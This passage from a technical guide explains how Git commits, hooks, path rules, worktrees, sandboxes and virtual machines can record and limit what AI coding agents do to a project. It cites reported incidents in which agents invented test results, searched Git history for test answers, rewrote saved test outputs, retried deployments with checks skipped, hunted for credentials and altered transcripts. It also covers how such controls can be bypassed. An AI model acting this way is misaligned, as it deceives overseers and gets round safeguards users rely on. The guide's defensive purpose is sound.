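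| A command overwrites a file and restores it before the next commit | Both snapshots are the same | A log of the command, or a snapshot taken by the filesystem |

These gaps cover a large share of known problems. Of the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined, 42% involved harm outside the project directory and 17% involved leaked secrets. People are more likely to report serious or unusual problems, so these figures don't show how often ordinary sessions go wrong. But they suggest that a developer who relies only on Git will have no record of many of the worst cases.

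Automatic commits can also record too much. A hook that adds every new file will commit `.env`, including any passwords in it, unless Git ignores the file. Deleting the file later doesn't remove the passwords from earlier commits, so if the branch then goes to a shared server, everyone with access can read them. The developer should check `.gitignore` before turning on automatic commits.

The agent can read the history too. Anthropic reports that Claude models have searched a repository's Git history for the answers to a coding test. Anyone who uses a repository to evaluate an agent should therefore give it a copy without the commits that contain the solution.

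### Why a commit message is only a claim

Commit 3 in the shop might have the message "Tidy up receipt formatting". That may honestly describe what the agent intended, but it omits the one effect that matters. Git stores the message without checking it against the changes.

Aider sends the diff and the chat history to a second, usually cheaper model, which writes the commit message. The message is probably more accurate than one based only on the agent's plan, since the model is given the actual changes. But the chat history includes the agent's account of its work, and mistakes in that account can end up in the message.

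Agents' accounts are sometimes badly wrong. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent responded to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In another 11%, it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results or claiming to have fixed bugs that were still there. These cases all come from sessions that went wrong, so most commit messages are probably much more reliable. But reviewers most need accurate messages when a session goes wrong.

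A message is still useful for finding a commit or learning what the agent was trying to do. But the reviewer has to read the diff to see what changed, and someone has to run the tests on that commit to find out whether they pass. A hook that makes the commits can also add facts to the message that don't come from the model, such as the tool's name, the exact command and the session ID.

### How long Git keeps abandoned commits

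After the reset to commit 2, commits 3 to 5 would no longer be part of the branch. If the developer hadn't created `overnight-record`, no branch would point to them, but Git wouldn't delete them immediately.

Git keeps a reflog, a local list of where each branch has pointed. The developer can find commit 5 there and create a branch from it. By default, Git removes reflog entries after 90 days, or after 30 days if the commit isn't in the branch's current history. The 30-day limit applies to commits 3 to 5.

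Once nothing refers to a commit, Git's cleanup can delete it if it is more than two weeks old. An abandoned commit that has been in the reflog for 30 days is usually older than that, so the next cleanup can remove it. Some commands start a cleanup automatically when the repository has about 6,700 loose objects, which Git hasn't yet packed together. At four objects per commit, an agent that makes small edits would reach that number after roughly 1,700 automatic commits.

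The 30-day period can end early. Deleting a branch also deletes its reflog, and removing a worktree deletes that worktree's reflog. If a developer combines the agent's commits into one, merges it and then deletes the branch and the worktree, the original commits may have only the two-week limit left. Anyone who wants the detailed history for a later investigation should keep a branch or tag (a permanent label) that points to it.

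Developers can set all these periods to "never", which keeps everything, or to "now", which keeps nothing. The agent can normally change the same settings through its shell, so the reflog isn't a reliable record of the agent's actions, though it is useful for recovering from accidents.

### Making the record harder to change

The simplest improvement is to push each automatic commit to a server where the agent can't rewrite history. The server should accept new commits on the agent's branch but refuse to delete the branch or replace existing commits. Because the server keeps the earlier hashes and files, the developer can detect a change and recover the original. If the agent rewrites its local history, the next push fails. Reverts still work because they only add commits, but a reset branch would no longer match the server's copy.

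This protects only commits that have reached the server, so a hook should push soon after each commit. The developer should also check what a push triggers. If GitHub runs the shop's workflow scripts on every new commit, an automatic push could run untested code with access to the project's passwords.

Another option is to make the commits from a separate account. A small program running under that account reads the project directory and commits to a repository that the agent's account can't write to. The agent can still change the project's files, but not the saved versions. The program has to treat the directory's contents as untrusted, and in particular it shouldn't run any Git hooks it finds there.

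Signing helps show who made a commit. Anyone can set a commit's author and committer to any name, so a label such as "(aider)" is only a convention. With a cryptographic signature, a reviewer can use the signer's public key to check that someone with the matching private key signed exactly this commit. Git has supported signed commits since version 1.7.9.

The signed contents include the parent's ID, so the signature also covers all the earlier history. Linus Torvalds, who created Git, gave this as his reason in 2005 for putting signatures inside the repository. He wanted people who copied an archive to be able to verify it without an outside record.

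Signatures have two weaknesses. If the key is on the developer's machine and unlocked, a program the agent starts may be able to use it, so the signature proves only that someone or something had access to the key. Signatures also don't show whether later commits are missing. If a program moves the branch from commit 5 back to commit 2, the signature on commit 2 is still valid. Detecting the change requires a copy of commit 5's ID stored somewhere else.

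For the shop, pushing to a restricted server is probably the best first step, because it provides both a backup and evidence. Signing becomes more useful when several people and agents push to the same server and a reviewer needs to know which of them made a commit.

### Separate worktrees for separate agents

Suppose the developer wants one agent to repair the cart while another redesigns the receipts. If both work in `shop/`, one agent may run the tests while the other has a half-finished edit on disk, and an automatic commit will mix their changes. A worktree gives each agent its own directory:

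```
git worktree add -b agent/cart ../shop-cart
git worktree add -b agent/receipts ../shop-receipts
```

Each command creates a new branch and puts its files in a new directory. The manual for Git explains which parts each worktree has to itself and which it shares:

| Separate in each worktree | Shared by all worktrees |
|---|---|
| The project files on disk | The object database, which contains every saved version |
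| The index, which lists what goes into the next commit | Branches and tags |
| The record of which branch or commit is in use | The repository's configuration, by default |
| The state of a bisection | Git hooks |

Git normally refuses to check out the same branch in two worktrees, so two agents don't commit to one branch by accident. A developer can run a bisection in one worktree while an agent continues working in another. Worktrees share Git's objects, so a commit made in one is immediately available in the others, and a new worktree needs disk space only for its files.

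A new worktree contains only tracked files. The shop's `data/orders.db` won't be in `../shop-cart`, so a test that opens the database by its relative path can't damage the real one. If the test fails because the database is missing, the developer should supply one with invented orders. The same applies to `.env` if Git ignores it.

Agents in separate worktrees may still collide by using the same network port, cache or test database. They also share Git's stash, a list of changes set aside for later, so one agent can pick up changes that another put there.

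Worktrees prevent accidents, but they aren't a security boundary. Both agents normally run under the developer's account, so either can reach the other's files through the shell. The worktrees also share a configuration file that can specify where Git looks for hooks, so a change made from one worktree can affect which program runs when the developer next commits in another. Git can store extra settings for a single worktree, but every worktree still reads the shared file.

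A full clone (a second copy of the repository) has its own branches, configuration and hooks rather than shared ones. But keeping one agent out of another's files still requires a separate account, a sandbox or a virtual machine.

### The merge as the point of decision

Separate worktrees only postpone some conflicts. The receipts agent might rename a function that the cart agent has started to call from a new file. Git can merge the two branches without reporting a conflict, because they changed different lines, but the combined program won't run. The tests therefore have to run on the merged result as well as on each branch.

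The merge is also a practical point for a person to decide what to accept. Until then, the agent's commits stay on a separate branch and are easy to reject. Developers usually decide through a pull request, which asks to merge one branch into another and shows reviewers the diff.

Hosting services such as GitHub let a project protect its main branch. The server then refuses direct pushes and merges a pull request only when it meets set conditions, such as passing tests and a person's approval. The shop can use this to keep its rule about tests where the agent can't edit it, as long as the agent has no credentials for changing the rule or approving its own pull requests.

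The tests also need protection, because a pull request can pass by changing the saved answers or the workflow that runs the tests. The developer should require a named person's approval for any change to `tests/golden/` or `.github/workflows/`. This would have caught commit 4, because the diff would have shown the rewritten receipt in a file that the agent had no permission to change.

### The strain on human review

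Human approval is valuable only if reviewers have time to read the changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

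The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many, and the typical request had grown from 35 to 61 lines. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
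| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Nearly all of the fall in human review was in reviews with comments. Reviewers had more and larger requests to read, and the typical reviewer's number of silent approvals doubled while commented reviews stayed the same. As with permission prompts, approval alone doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless, but superficial review is the most likely explanation for at least part of the change.

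The company's code didn't obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on the tools, so other companies may see smaller changes.

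Data from other projects suggest a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per thousand lines of code declined across several ways of dividing the data. In 332 active repositories, people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, typically by 8 percentage points. That gap wasn't consistent when the figures were weighted by contributor, so the decline in comments is the firmer result.

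*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a disagreement between developers who regard human review as the bottleneck and those who want people involved at every step. The company StrongDM takes the first view to an extreme and forbids human code review in its instructions to agents. That approach depends on automated tests catching the problems that matter, but an agent's own test run can weaken those tests, as the shop's rewritten receipt shows.

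Teams can also limit how much the agents produce. Bloomberg tried this with Pomona, a system that proposes small improvements to existing code. According to *Pomona* (2026), the first team to use it aimed for one pull request a day and required a person to review each one. Over 55 working days, the system produced 39 pull requests and the team accepted 32. The median request closed in just over two hours. Reviewers accepted 25 without comment, which could mean that the changes were simple or that the reviews were brief, but with so few requests the team had time to read them.

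A limit like this suits routine maintenance better than it suits a company that wants to double its output. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may merge without human review, and setting targets for the depth of review as well as for output. In the shop, a change to a comment could merge once the tests pass, while a change to prices, saved answers or workflow scripts would wait for a person. The server should tell these changes apart by the files in the diff rather than by the pull request's description or commit messages, because the agent writes both.

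## What the three mechanisms guarantee together

A merge rule on the server can reject a rewritten receipt, but only after the agent has finished. Path rules, hooks and automatic commits apply while the agent works, and each covers some of what the others miss. Together they protect the shop's source code well, but protect its passwords and customer orders much less.

### One configuration for the shop

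The settings below combine the earlier path rules with `gate.py`, which refuses commits until the tests pass, and a new script, `record.py`, which makes the automatic commits:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Edit(/src/**)", "Edit(/tests/**)",
      "Bash(npm test)", "Bash(git add *)", "Bash(git commit *)"
    ],
    "deny": [
      "Read(.env)", "Edit(/tests/golden/**)", "Edit(/.github/**)",
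      "Edit(/data/**)", "Edit(/.claude/**)"
    ],
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  },
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [
      {"matcher": "Bash", "hooks": [
        {"type": "command", "command": "python3", "onFailure": "block",
         "args": ["${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/gate.py"]}]}
    ],
    "PostToolUse": [
      {"matcher": "Bash", "hooks": [
        {"type": "command", "command": "python3",
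         "args": ["${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/gate.py"]}]},
      {"matcher": "Edit|Write|Bash", "hooks": [
        {"type": "command", "command": "python3",
         "args": ["${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/record.py"]}]}
    ],
    "PostToolUseFailure": [
      {"matcher": "Edit|Write|Bash", "hooks": [
        {"type": "command", "command": "python3",
         "args": ["${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/record.py"]}]}
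    ],
    "Stop": [
      {"hooks": [
        {"type": "command", "command": "python3",
         "args": ["${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/record.py"]}]}
    ],
    "ConfigChange": [
      {"hooks": [
        {"type": "command", "command": "python3",
         "args": ["-c", "import sys; sys.exit(2)"]}]}
    ]
  }
}
```

The developer starts the session in `dontAsk` mode, so nothing waits for a person's approval. Anthropic's `disableBypassPermissionsMode` setting blocks the mode that skips permission prompts.

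The `ConfigChange` event occurs when another program changes a settings file during a session. The one-line hook rejects every such change, including the developer's own, so the session continues under the rules it started with. The developer's changes take effect in the next session.

`record.py` saves the state of the project after each edit or shell command:

```python
import json, os, subprocess, sys
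from pathlib import Path

call = json.load(sys.stdin)
store = Path.home() / ".shop-gate"
store.mkdir(exist_ok=True)
env = {**os.environ, "GIT_INDEX_FILE": str(store / "record-index")}

def git(*args):
    result = subprocess.run(
        ["git", "-C", os.environ["CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR"], *args],
        env=env, check=True, capture_output=True, text=True)
    return result.stdout.strip()

git("add", "--all")
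tree = git("write-tree")
if tree != git("rev-parse", "agent-record^{tree}"):
    details = call.get("tool_input", {})
    message = details.get("command") or details.get("file_path") or "End of turn"
    commit = git("commit-tree", tree, "-p", "agent-record", "-m", message)
    git("update-ref", "refs/heads/agent-record", commit)
    git("push", "record", "agent-record")
```

The automatic commits go to a branch called `agent-record`, which the developer creates beforehand. The script keeps its own list of staged files, so it doesn't disturb what the agent has staged. The agent's own commits go to its working branch, where `gate.py` applies. After each automatic commit, the script pushes to a server called `record`, which runs no workflows and rejects attempts to delete or rewrite the branch. Git has to ignore `.env`, as with any automatic commits.

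The script also runs at the end of each turn to save changes made by programs that were still running when their tool call ended. Anthropic recommends an end-of-turn scan for hooks that must cover every file change.

The deny rule and `gate.py` don't reliably stop the receipt from being rewritten, but `record.py` saves the change in a commit labelled `npm test`, so the developer can find and reverse it. The merge rule on the server keeps the change out of the main branch.

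### Seven events

The table shows what this configuration does with the sandbox off. A direct request is either a call to a file tool or a shell command that itself names the action.

| Event | Does it prevent the event? | Does it record it? | Does it reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a tracked file, such as a saved receipt | Direct requests only | Yes, in the next automatic commit | Yes |
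| Deleting an ignored file, such as `data/orders.db` | Direct requests only | Only the command | No |
| Reading a secret in `.env` | Most direct requests | Only direct requests | No |
| Writing outside the project, such as to `~/.bashrc` | Direct requests only | Only the command | No |
| Contacting the network | Direct requests only | Only the command | No |
| Changing the controls in `.claude/` | Direct requests, and changed settings don't take effect during the session | Yes, unless the change stops `record.py` | The files, but not what happened while a check was off |
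| Rewriting history | Most direct requests | Yes, for commits that reached the server | Yes, for commits that reached the server |

Together, the three mechanisms block most of the ways an agent could read secrets or rewrite Git history, but not all of them. A recursive search can still expose secrets if it happens to include `.env`, and `git commit` can still replace the latest commit when run with `--amend`.

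Path rules and hooks give similar protection in every row because both apply to tool calls but not to the programs those calls start. The agent also writes some of the tests that `npm test` runs. A University of Vermont guide to Claude Code warns of the same gap between file tools and the shell, and lecture slides from UT Austin recommend using the operating-system sandbox as well.

Whether the configuration can record and reverse an event depends mainly on whether Git tracks the file. Git does track the controls, but Claude Code rereads the hook scripts each time it runs them, so a changed `gate.py` would take effect at once. `ConfigChange` wouldn't prevent this because it covers settings and skills, not hook scripts. Keeping the scripts in a directory that only another account can write to is safer than keeping them in the project.

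### What 290 public reports show

These gaps matter because agents run into them. Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. GitHub issues accounted for 205 of the reports, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The reports covered 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61) and Cursor (37).

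The researchers classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They defined categories of causes and effects by analysing 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work and refined the definitions. Comparing the agent's labels with the manual analysis of the first 100 was a useful check but not an independent test, because those reports had also shaped the categories.

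The effects below come from the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row leaves out reports where the answer was unknown.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote to files (44%), deleted them (39%) or leaked secrets (17%) |
| Where was the harm? | Inside the project (58%), or outside it in system files (15%), user files (14%) or secrets (13%) |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately (83%), later (10%) or never (8%) |
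| Could the user recover? | Easily (31%), with substantial effort (29%), only partly (17%) or not at all (23%) |

So 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved some permanent loss, including personal data with no backup.

The researchers identified the harness as a cause in 218 of the 290 reports, the model in 168 and the user's review in 105. Some reports had several causes. The harness failures included 77 cases where rules on file tools didn't cover shell commands, and 52 where a filter checked a command's text but not its effect on files. In another 41, a sandbox blocked legitimate work or left files inside it exposed.

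The figure of 218 probably overstates the harness's share of the problem. People use GitHub issues to report faults in software, so a sample drawn mostly from there will contain many complaints about the harness. The category is also broad. It includes 130 reports where a fixed policy was too permissive or too strict, and almost any accident can be attributed to a policy that was too permissive.

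Above all, the sample of 290 can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many sessions took place without a report. It also can't be used to rank the harnesses. Claude Code may have more reports than Cursor because it has more users, or because its users file more issues on GitHub. The sample also misses harm that nobody noticed. Most of the cases in which the affected user stayed unaware came from security researchers, so silent leaks may be much more common than the figures suggest.

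Anthropic used a model to grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 for harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the sample included only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. The rates for ordinary sessions are presumably much lower, but the analysis doesn't include them.

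The 290 reports are still good evidence that these failures happen in several products. For the shop, the 77 cases involving the shell matter most, because the seven events showed the same gap.

### Agents compared with operating systems

Li and colleagues took 116 protection mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for an equivalent of each in coding agents. They found that 11 worked essentially as they do in an operating system. Another 26 existed in a weaker form, for example because they depended on the model's cooperation, and 14 worked differently. The other 65 were missing, including resource limits, a separate privilege level for untrusted input, and logs the agent can't alter.

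The count of 65 gives a missing debugger the same weight as a missing access check, so it isn't a count of security holes. The operating system can supply some protections from outside the agent, such as a memory limit. The researchers also reached 84 of the 116 verdicts by analysing documentation and design.

Thirteen experiments tested 25 of the mechanisms on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, with the same model behind all three. In some runs, a script issued fixed tool calls in place of the model to show whether the harness would block an action. In others, the model decided what to do. The main finding was that access checks are built into individual tools rather than applied to the process. The experiments supported 16 of the verdicts, refined 7 and changed 2 from "missing" to the weaker form.

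Several other results affect the shop's configuration:

- Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task while the task's process was still running. A stopped test run may therefore go on changing files, and `record.py` may label those changes with a later command.
- Claude Code and Codex CLI let the agent rewrite its own session transcript when permission checks were off. All three harnesses also loaded altered transcripts without checking them. The commits on the server are therefore better evidence than the transcript, at least for tracked files.
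- Subagents could write outside the project exactly when the main agent could, in all 45 runs. According to Anthropic, hooks from settings files also run for subagents, so `gate.py` applies to them.
- In all 99 valid runs where another program changed a file at the same time, the model kept that program's edit. Most of the tools would have allowed the model to overwrite it.

An agent's good behaviour can hide a missing check. A developer watching the 99 runs would have seen no lost edits and might have assumed that the harness prevented them.

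The researchers repeated each condition with the real model only five times, in unattended sessions with fixed versions of the software. By their calculation, an outcome seen in all five runs could still have a true frequency as low as 57%. They also didn't measure how often attacks succeed. These limits matter less for the scripted runs, which show what the harness permits regardless of what the model would have done.

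Li and colleagues give top priority to rollback and a log that the agent can't alter. `record.py` and a restricted server provide modest versions of both, but only for files that Git tracks.

### Does deterministic code guarantee a rule?

Anthropic says hooks provide "deterministic control", because certain actions always happen and don't depend on the model choosing them. It is tempting to conclude that a hook guarantees its rule. That conclusion needs four premises:

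1. The hook gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input.
2. The harness runs the hook at every matching event and blocks the action if the hook fails.
3. Every action that would break the rule triggers such an event and gives the hook enough information to recognise it.
4. The agent can't change the hook or anything the hook relies on.

Premise 1 is true of an ordinary script, but not of a hook that calls a model. Even for a script, it offers only limited reassurance, because a faulty script will make the same mistake every time.

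Premise 2 depends on the settings, including `onFailure`, and on the Claude Code version. Claude Code's Monitor tool also starts shell commands, and according to Anthropic, hooks registered for Bash run on those commands only in version 2.1.314 and later. In earlier versions, even a correct `gate.py` wouldn't have run on them.

Premise 3 is false for most of the shop's rules, because the test program can break them without a further tool call.

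Li and colleagues give some support to premise 4. They judged several defences by Anderson's criteria and rated hooks tamper-proof and impossible to bypass, but only partly verifiable. They add that such a rating holds only for the route a check covers. In their experiments, all three agents could write to their settings files when permission checks were off, although the researchers didn't test whether the harness adopted the changes. The rating therefore applies more to a hook in managed settings than to a script in the project directory.

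A hook can still do a narrower job. It can route every shell command into a layer that checks file accesses, without judging whether the command is safe. A hook can enforce this routing because it receives each tool call before the call runs. Zhong and colleagues use hooks this way to route commands into YoloFS. The layer then enforces the rule about files, and the hook only ensures that commands run inside it.

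### Does Git justify broad write access?

A similar argument starts from version control. Git makes edits reversible, so the agent can have broad write access. Anthropic relies on a limited form of this when auto mode allows edits inside the project without review. The full argument also has four premises:

1. Git has a copy of whatever the agent changes.
2. Somebody notices a bad change while that copy still exists.
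3. Restoring the files undoes the harm.
4. The agent can't destroy the copy.

Premise 1 fails for ignored files, files outside the repository and uncommitted work. Anthropic now partly addresses the last problem by giving the auto mode classifier the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted changes.

Premise 2 is usually true, since users noticed most of the reported harm immediately and Git keeps old versions for weeks. But some damage is easy to miss. One report that Zhong and colleagues collected involved deleted code, which is hard to spot when the deletion also makes the error messages go away.

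Premise 3 fails when the change has already had effects elsewhere, such as a deployment. Premise 4 requires a copy that the agent can't reach, so `record.py` pushes to a restricted server.

None of these problems affects ordinary source code with automatic commits. A path rule couldn't replace Git there anyway, because a harmful edit to `src/cart.js` has the same path as a good one. These points justify broad access to `src/` and most of `tests/`, but not to `data/` or `.github/`.

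The argument also treats "write access" as a single thing. Permission to edit `src/` confines the agent's changes to that directory only if the agent has nothing but the file tools. If it can also run `npm test`, it can change anything the developer can, and Git can't reverse all of those changes.

### Four kinds of failure

The same configuration is much more useful against some failures than others. Anthropic gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it makes an honest mistake, reads the task too broadly, follows instructions planted by an attacker, or pursues a goal of its own.

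Honest mistakes often come from misjudging how far the effects of an action will spread. For example, the agent might think that `data/orders.db` holds test data. The deny rule would stop a direct edit, but not a test that clears the database before it starts. Other mistakes are purely technical, as when an agent described by Zhong and colleagues tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the command was missing an escape character. The shop's configuration would block that command, since no rule allows deletions through the shell. Most mistakes in a repair like this one will probably affect tracked code, which a revert can restore. A separate test database would keep tests from clearing the real orders.

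In several incidents in Anthropic's log, an overeager agent read its request too broadly. In one case, an agent that couldn't log in to a service searched through settings files for other credentials. In another, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Path rules help because their limits don't depend on how the agent interprets the request. The agent may still see a refusal as an obstacle to overcome, so when Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. The shop's hooks could include a similar message, which has a reasonable chance of working because the agent is trying to help.

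Prompt injection is harder to handle than accidental damage because an attacker chooses the action and can target whatever the configuration leaves open. The software developer Simon Willison treats the two as separate problems and worries more about prompt injection. Git is little use against a leak, and the path rules don't stop a program that the agent runs from reading `.env` and connecting to the network. Only 21 of the 290 reports involved injected instructions, but silent leaks are easy to miss. The best protection is to keep real passwords off the machine and restrict its network access.

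An agent that works against the rules is the hardest case. When Anthropic described how it built auto mode, it said it wasn't seeing this in practice. Against such an agent, the developer could rely only on controls that the agent's account can't change, such as the merge rules, the commits already on the server, and hooks in managed settings. The local scripts would offer little protection because they run and save their state under the same account as the agent. The server would still show every change to a tracked file up to the last push. If the pushes stop while those files keep changing, the developer should end the session and find out why.

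## Sandboxes, virtual machines and automated approval

The shop's path rules and hooks check only the agent's requests, so once `npm test` is running, it can open any file the developer can. Containment closes much of this gap by limiting a program while it runs. A program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system), to open a file or a network connection. A process sandbox, container or virtual machine controls what those requests can reach, both for that program and for any program it starts.

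One drawback is that someone has to set the boundary before the program starts. Another is that the boundary, like a path rule, doesn't distinguish good edits from bad ones.

### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox runs a command on the developer's own machine with fewer permissions than the developer has. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux.

Seatbelt is part of macOS. The harness writes a profile listing what the command may do, and the kernel enforces it. Bubblewrap instead gives the command its own view of the filesystem. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, shows how the command that Codex builds begins:

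```
bwrap --ro-bind / / --bind $CWD $CWD …
```

The first option makes the whole filesystem read-only, and the second makes the current directory writable again. A test program that tries to change `~/.bashrc` then gets an error.

Landlock, available since Linux 5.13, attaches rules about directories to the command's process without changing its view of the filesystem. A guide to Codex on Mintlify describes how Codex paired Landlock with seccomp, a filter on system calls that can block network access. According to Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025), Codex still worked this way in November 2025. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex now uses Bubblewrap with seccomp by default.

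Claude Code's sandbox is off until the developer turns it on, which is common for security mechanisms in harnesses. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 205 of these mechanisms across 40 harnesses and found that users had to switch on 109 of them.

For the shop, the developer could add these settings:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
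    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "autoAllowBashIfSandboxed": false
  }
}
```

The last three settings change defaults that would weaken the shop's protection:

- If a required package is missing, Claude Code normally runs commands without the sandbox. `failIfUnavailable` makes it refuse to start.
- When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent can normally ask to rerun it outside. According to Anthropic, an allow rule that matches the command also approves the rerun, so the shop's rule for `npm test` would let the tests run without the sandbox. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents this.
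- Claude Code normally approves most sandboxed commands automatically, whatever the permission mode. Setting `autoAllowBashIfSandboxed` to `false` keeps the shop's short list of permitted commands in force.

The developer doesn't have to list the forbidden paths again, because Claude Code adds the existing deny rules to the sandbox. It's still worth asking the agent to create a harmless file in `tests/golden/` through the shell to check that the attempt fails. If the rules carry over correctly, the sandbox changes what the test program can do:

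| What `npm test` tries to do | Without the sandbox | With the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite `tests/golden/receipt.txt` | Succeeds | Fails |
| Delete customers from `data/orders.db` | Succeeds | Fails |
| Read `.env` | Succeeds | Fails |
| Change `~/.bashrc` or `.claude/hooks/gate.py` | Succeeds | Fails |
| Upload data to a server nobody has approved | Succeeds | Fails |
| Read an SSH key in the home directory | Succeeds | Succeeds |
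| Delete `src/cart.js` | Succeeds | Succeeds, but Git can restore it |

The shell can no longer reach the saved state of `gate.py` in `~/.shop-gate` either. Hooks run outside the sandbox, so `record.py` can still push to its server.

The SSH key remains exposed because sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer by default. Another setting, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, blocks access to the home directory and other places with personal files. The sandbox also doesn't cover the file tools or MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools). The University of Vermont says the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

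Codex makes the whole `.git` directory read-only, which protects the local history but means the agent needs permission to leave the sandbox to commit. Claude Code's sandbox protects only Git's configuration and hooks, so the agent can commit, but the local history is unprotected. The shop needs the agent to commit, so it relies on the server's copy of the history.

### Work that fails inside a sandbox

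Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because most commands could run inside it without prompting the user. This figure measures interruptions rather than safety, but fewer prompts should also reduce approval fatigue.

Sandboxes block some legitimate work. Docker, a widely used container program, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and most database drivers can't connect to a server from inside it. Zhong and colleagues collected 41 reports of sandbox problems, including blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. In the shop, any test that writes to `data/orders.db` will now need a separate test database.

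Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox push users to turn it off altogether. Anthropic acknowledges a related weakness in Claude Code, where a program outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce it for each command. A persuasive injected instruction or a tired user clicking "approve" can therefore cause a command to run without the sandbox.

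The safest fix is usually to allow the one directory or network address that the command needs. Developers can also exempt a command from the sandbox, but it then runs with all their permissions. They shouldn't exempt a command that runs a script in the project, because the agent may be able to edit that script.

### Containers

A container gives a group of processes its own filesystem, usually from a prepared image, and its own process list and network. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape. gVisor, an open-source system from Google, reduces this risk by handling most system calls in a separate program, so the contained code has little direct access to the host's kernel.

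Anthropic uses gVisor for claude.ai, its chat product, which can write and run code on Anthropic's servers. Each session gets a temporary filesystem, and the code can't reach the user's computer. Anthropic was therefore mainly concerned with protecting its own infrastructure and keeping customers' sessions apart. The drawback is that the agent has no lasting workspace and can't work on files where the user keeps them.

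A developer can also run Claude Code in a container on their own machine. The container then holds the whole harness, including the file tools and hooks, so Anthropic recommends this kind of setup for fully unattended runs. Before launch, the developer has to choose which directories and credentials to make available and which network destinations to allow.

For the shop, a fresh clone of the repository would be the best thing to put in the container, because a clone, like a new worktree, leaves out ignored files such as `data/orders.db`. The cloud version of Codex similarly keeps secrets from the agent. It installs the project's dependencies with network access and any configured secrets, then removes the secrets before the agent starts and leaves the agent offline by default.

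Anything inside a container is still exposed. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container with the Codex sandbox turned off, a malicious project can steal everything in the container, including Codex's credentials. A container also doesn't limit what the harness sends to the model's provider, so if the agent reads a password, the provider receives it.

Anthropic's sandbox runtime is a lighter alternative that runs all of Claude Code inside Seatbelt or Bubblewrap. On Linux, it builds its list of protected files only at launch, so it doesn't protect the Git hooks of repositories the agent clones during the session.

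With any of these methods, changes to a shared project directory outlast the session. An agent confined to a container could alter a build script that the developer runs the next day with full permissions. The developer should therefore read the diff before running the code outside the container.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware provided by a program called the hypervisor. A program that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

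Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine. Many of its users can't judge a shell command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their approval. The virtual machine can access only two folders on the host, the one the user selects and a `.claude` folder. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine.

Cowork can give an agent read-only access to a folder, read-write access, or read-write access without deletion. The last option suits a folder of invoices that the agent should add to. The agent cannot delete an invoice, but it can still overwrite one with incorrect contents, so the user also needs a backup.

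At first, Cowork's agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant an exception. But if the machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable. Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside, so Claude can now help the user fix a machine that won't start. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network available to the code. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because they were hard to audit inside, so users and administrators now have to decide which of those servers to trust.

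Isolation also makes the agent harder to monitor. Companies often install endpoint detection software to spot attacks on employees' computers, but this software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company that relies on endpoint detection may reasonably prefer a process sandbox, which the software can monitor, even though the separation is weaker.

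### Egress control

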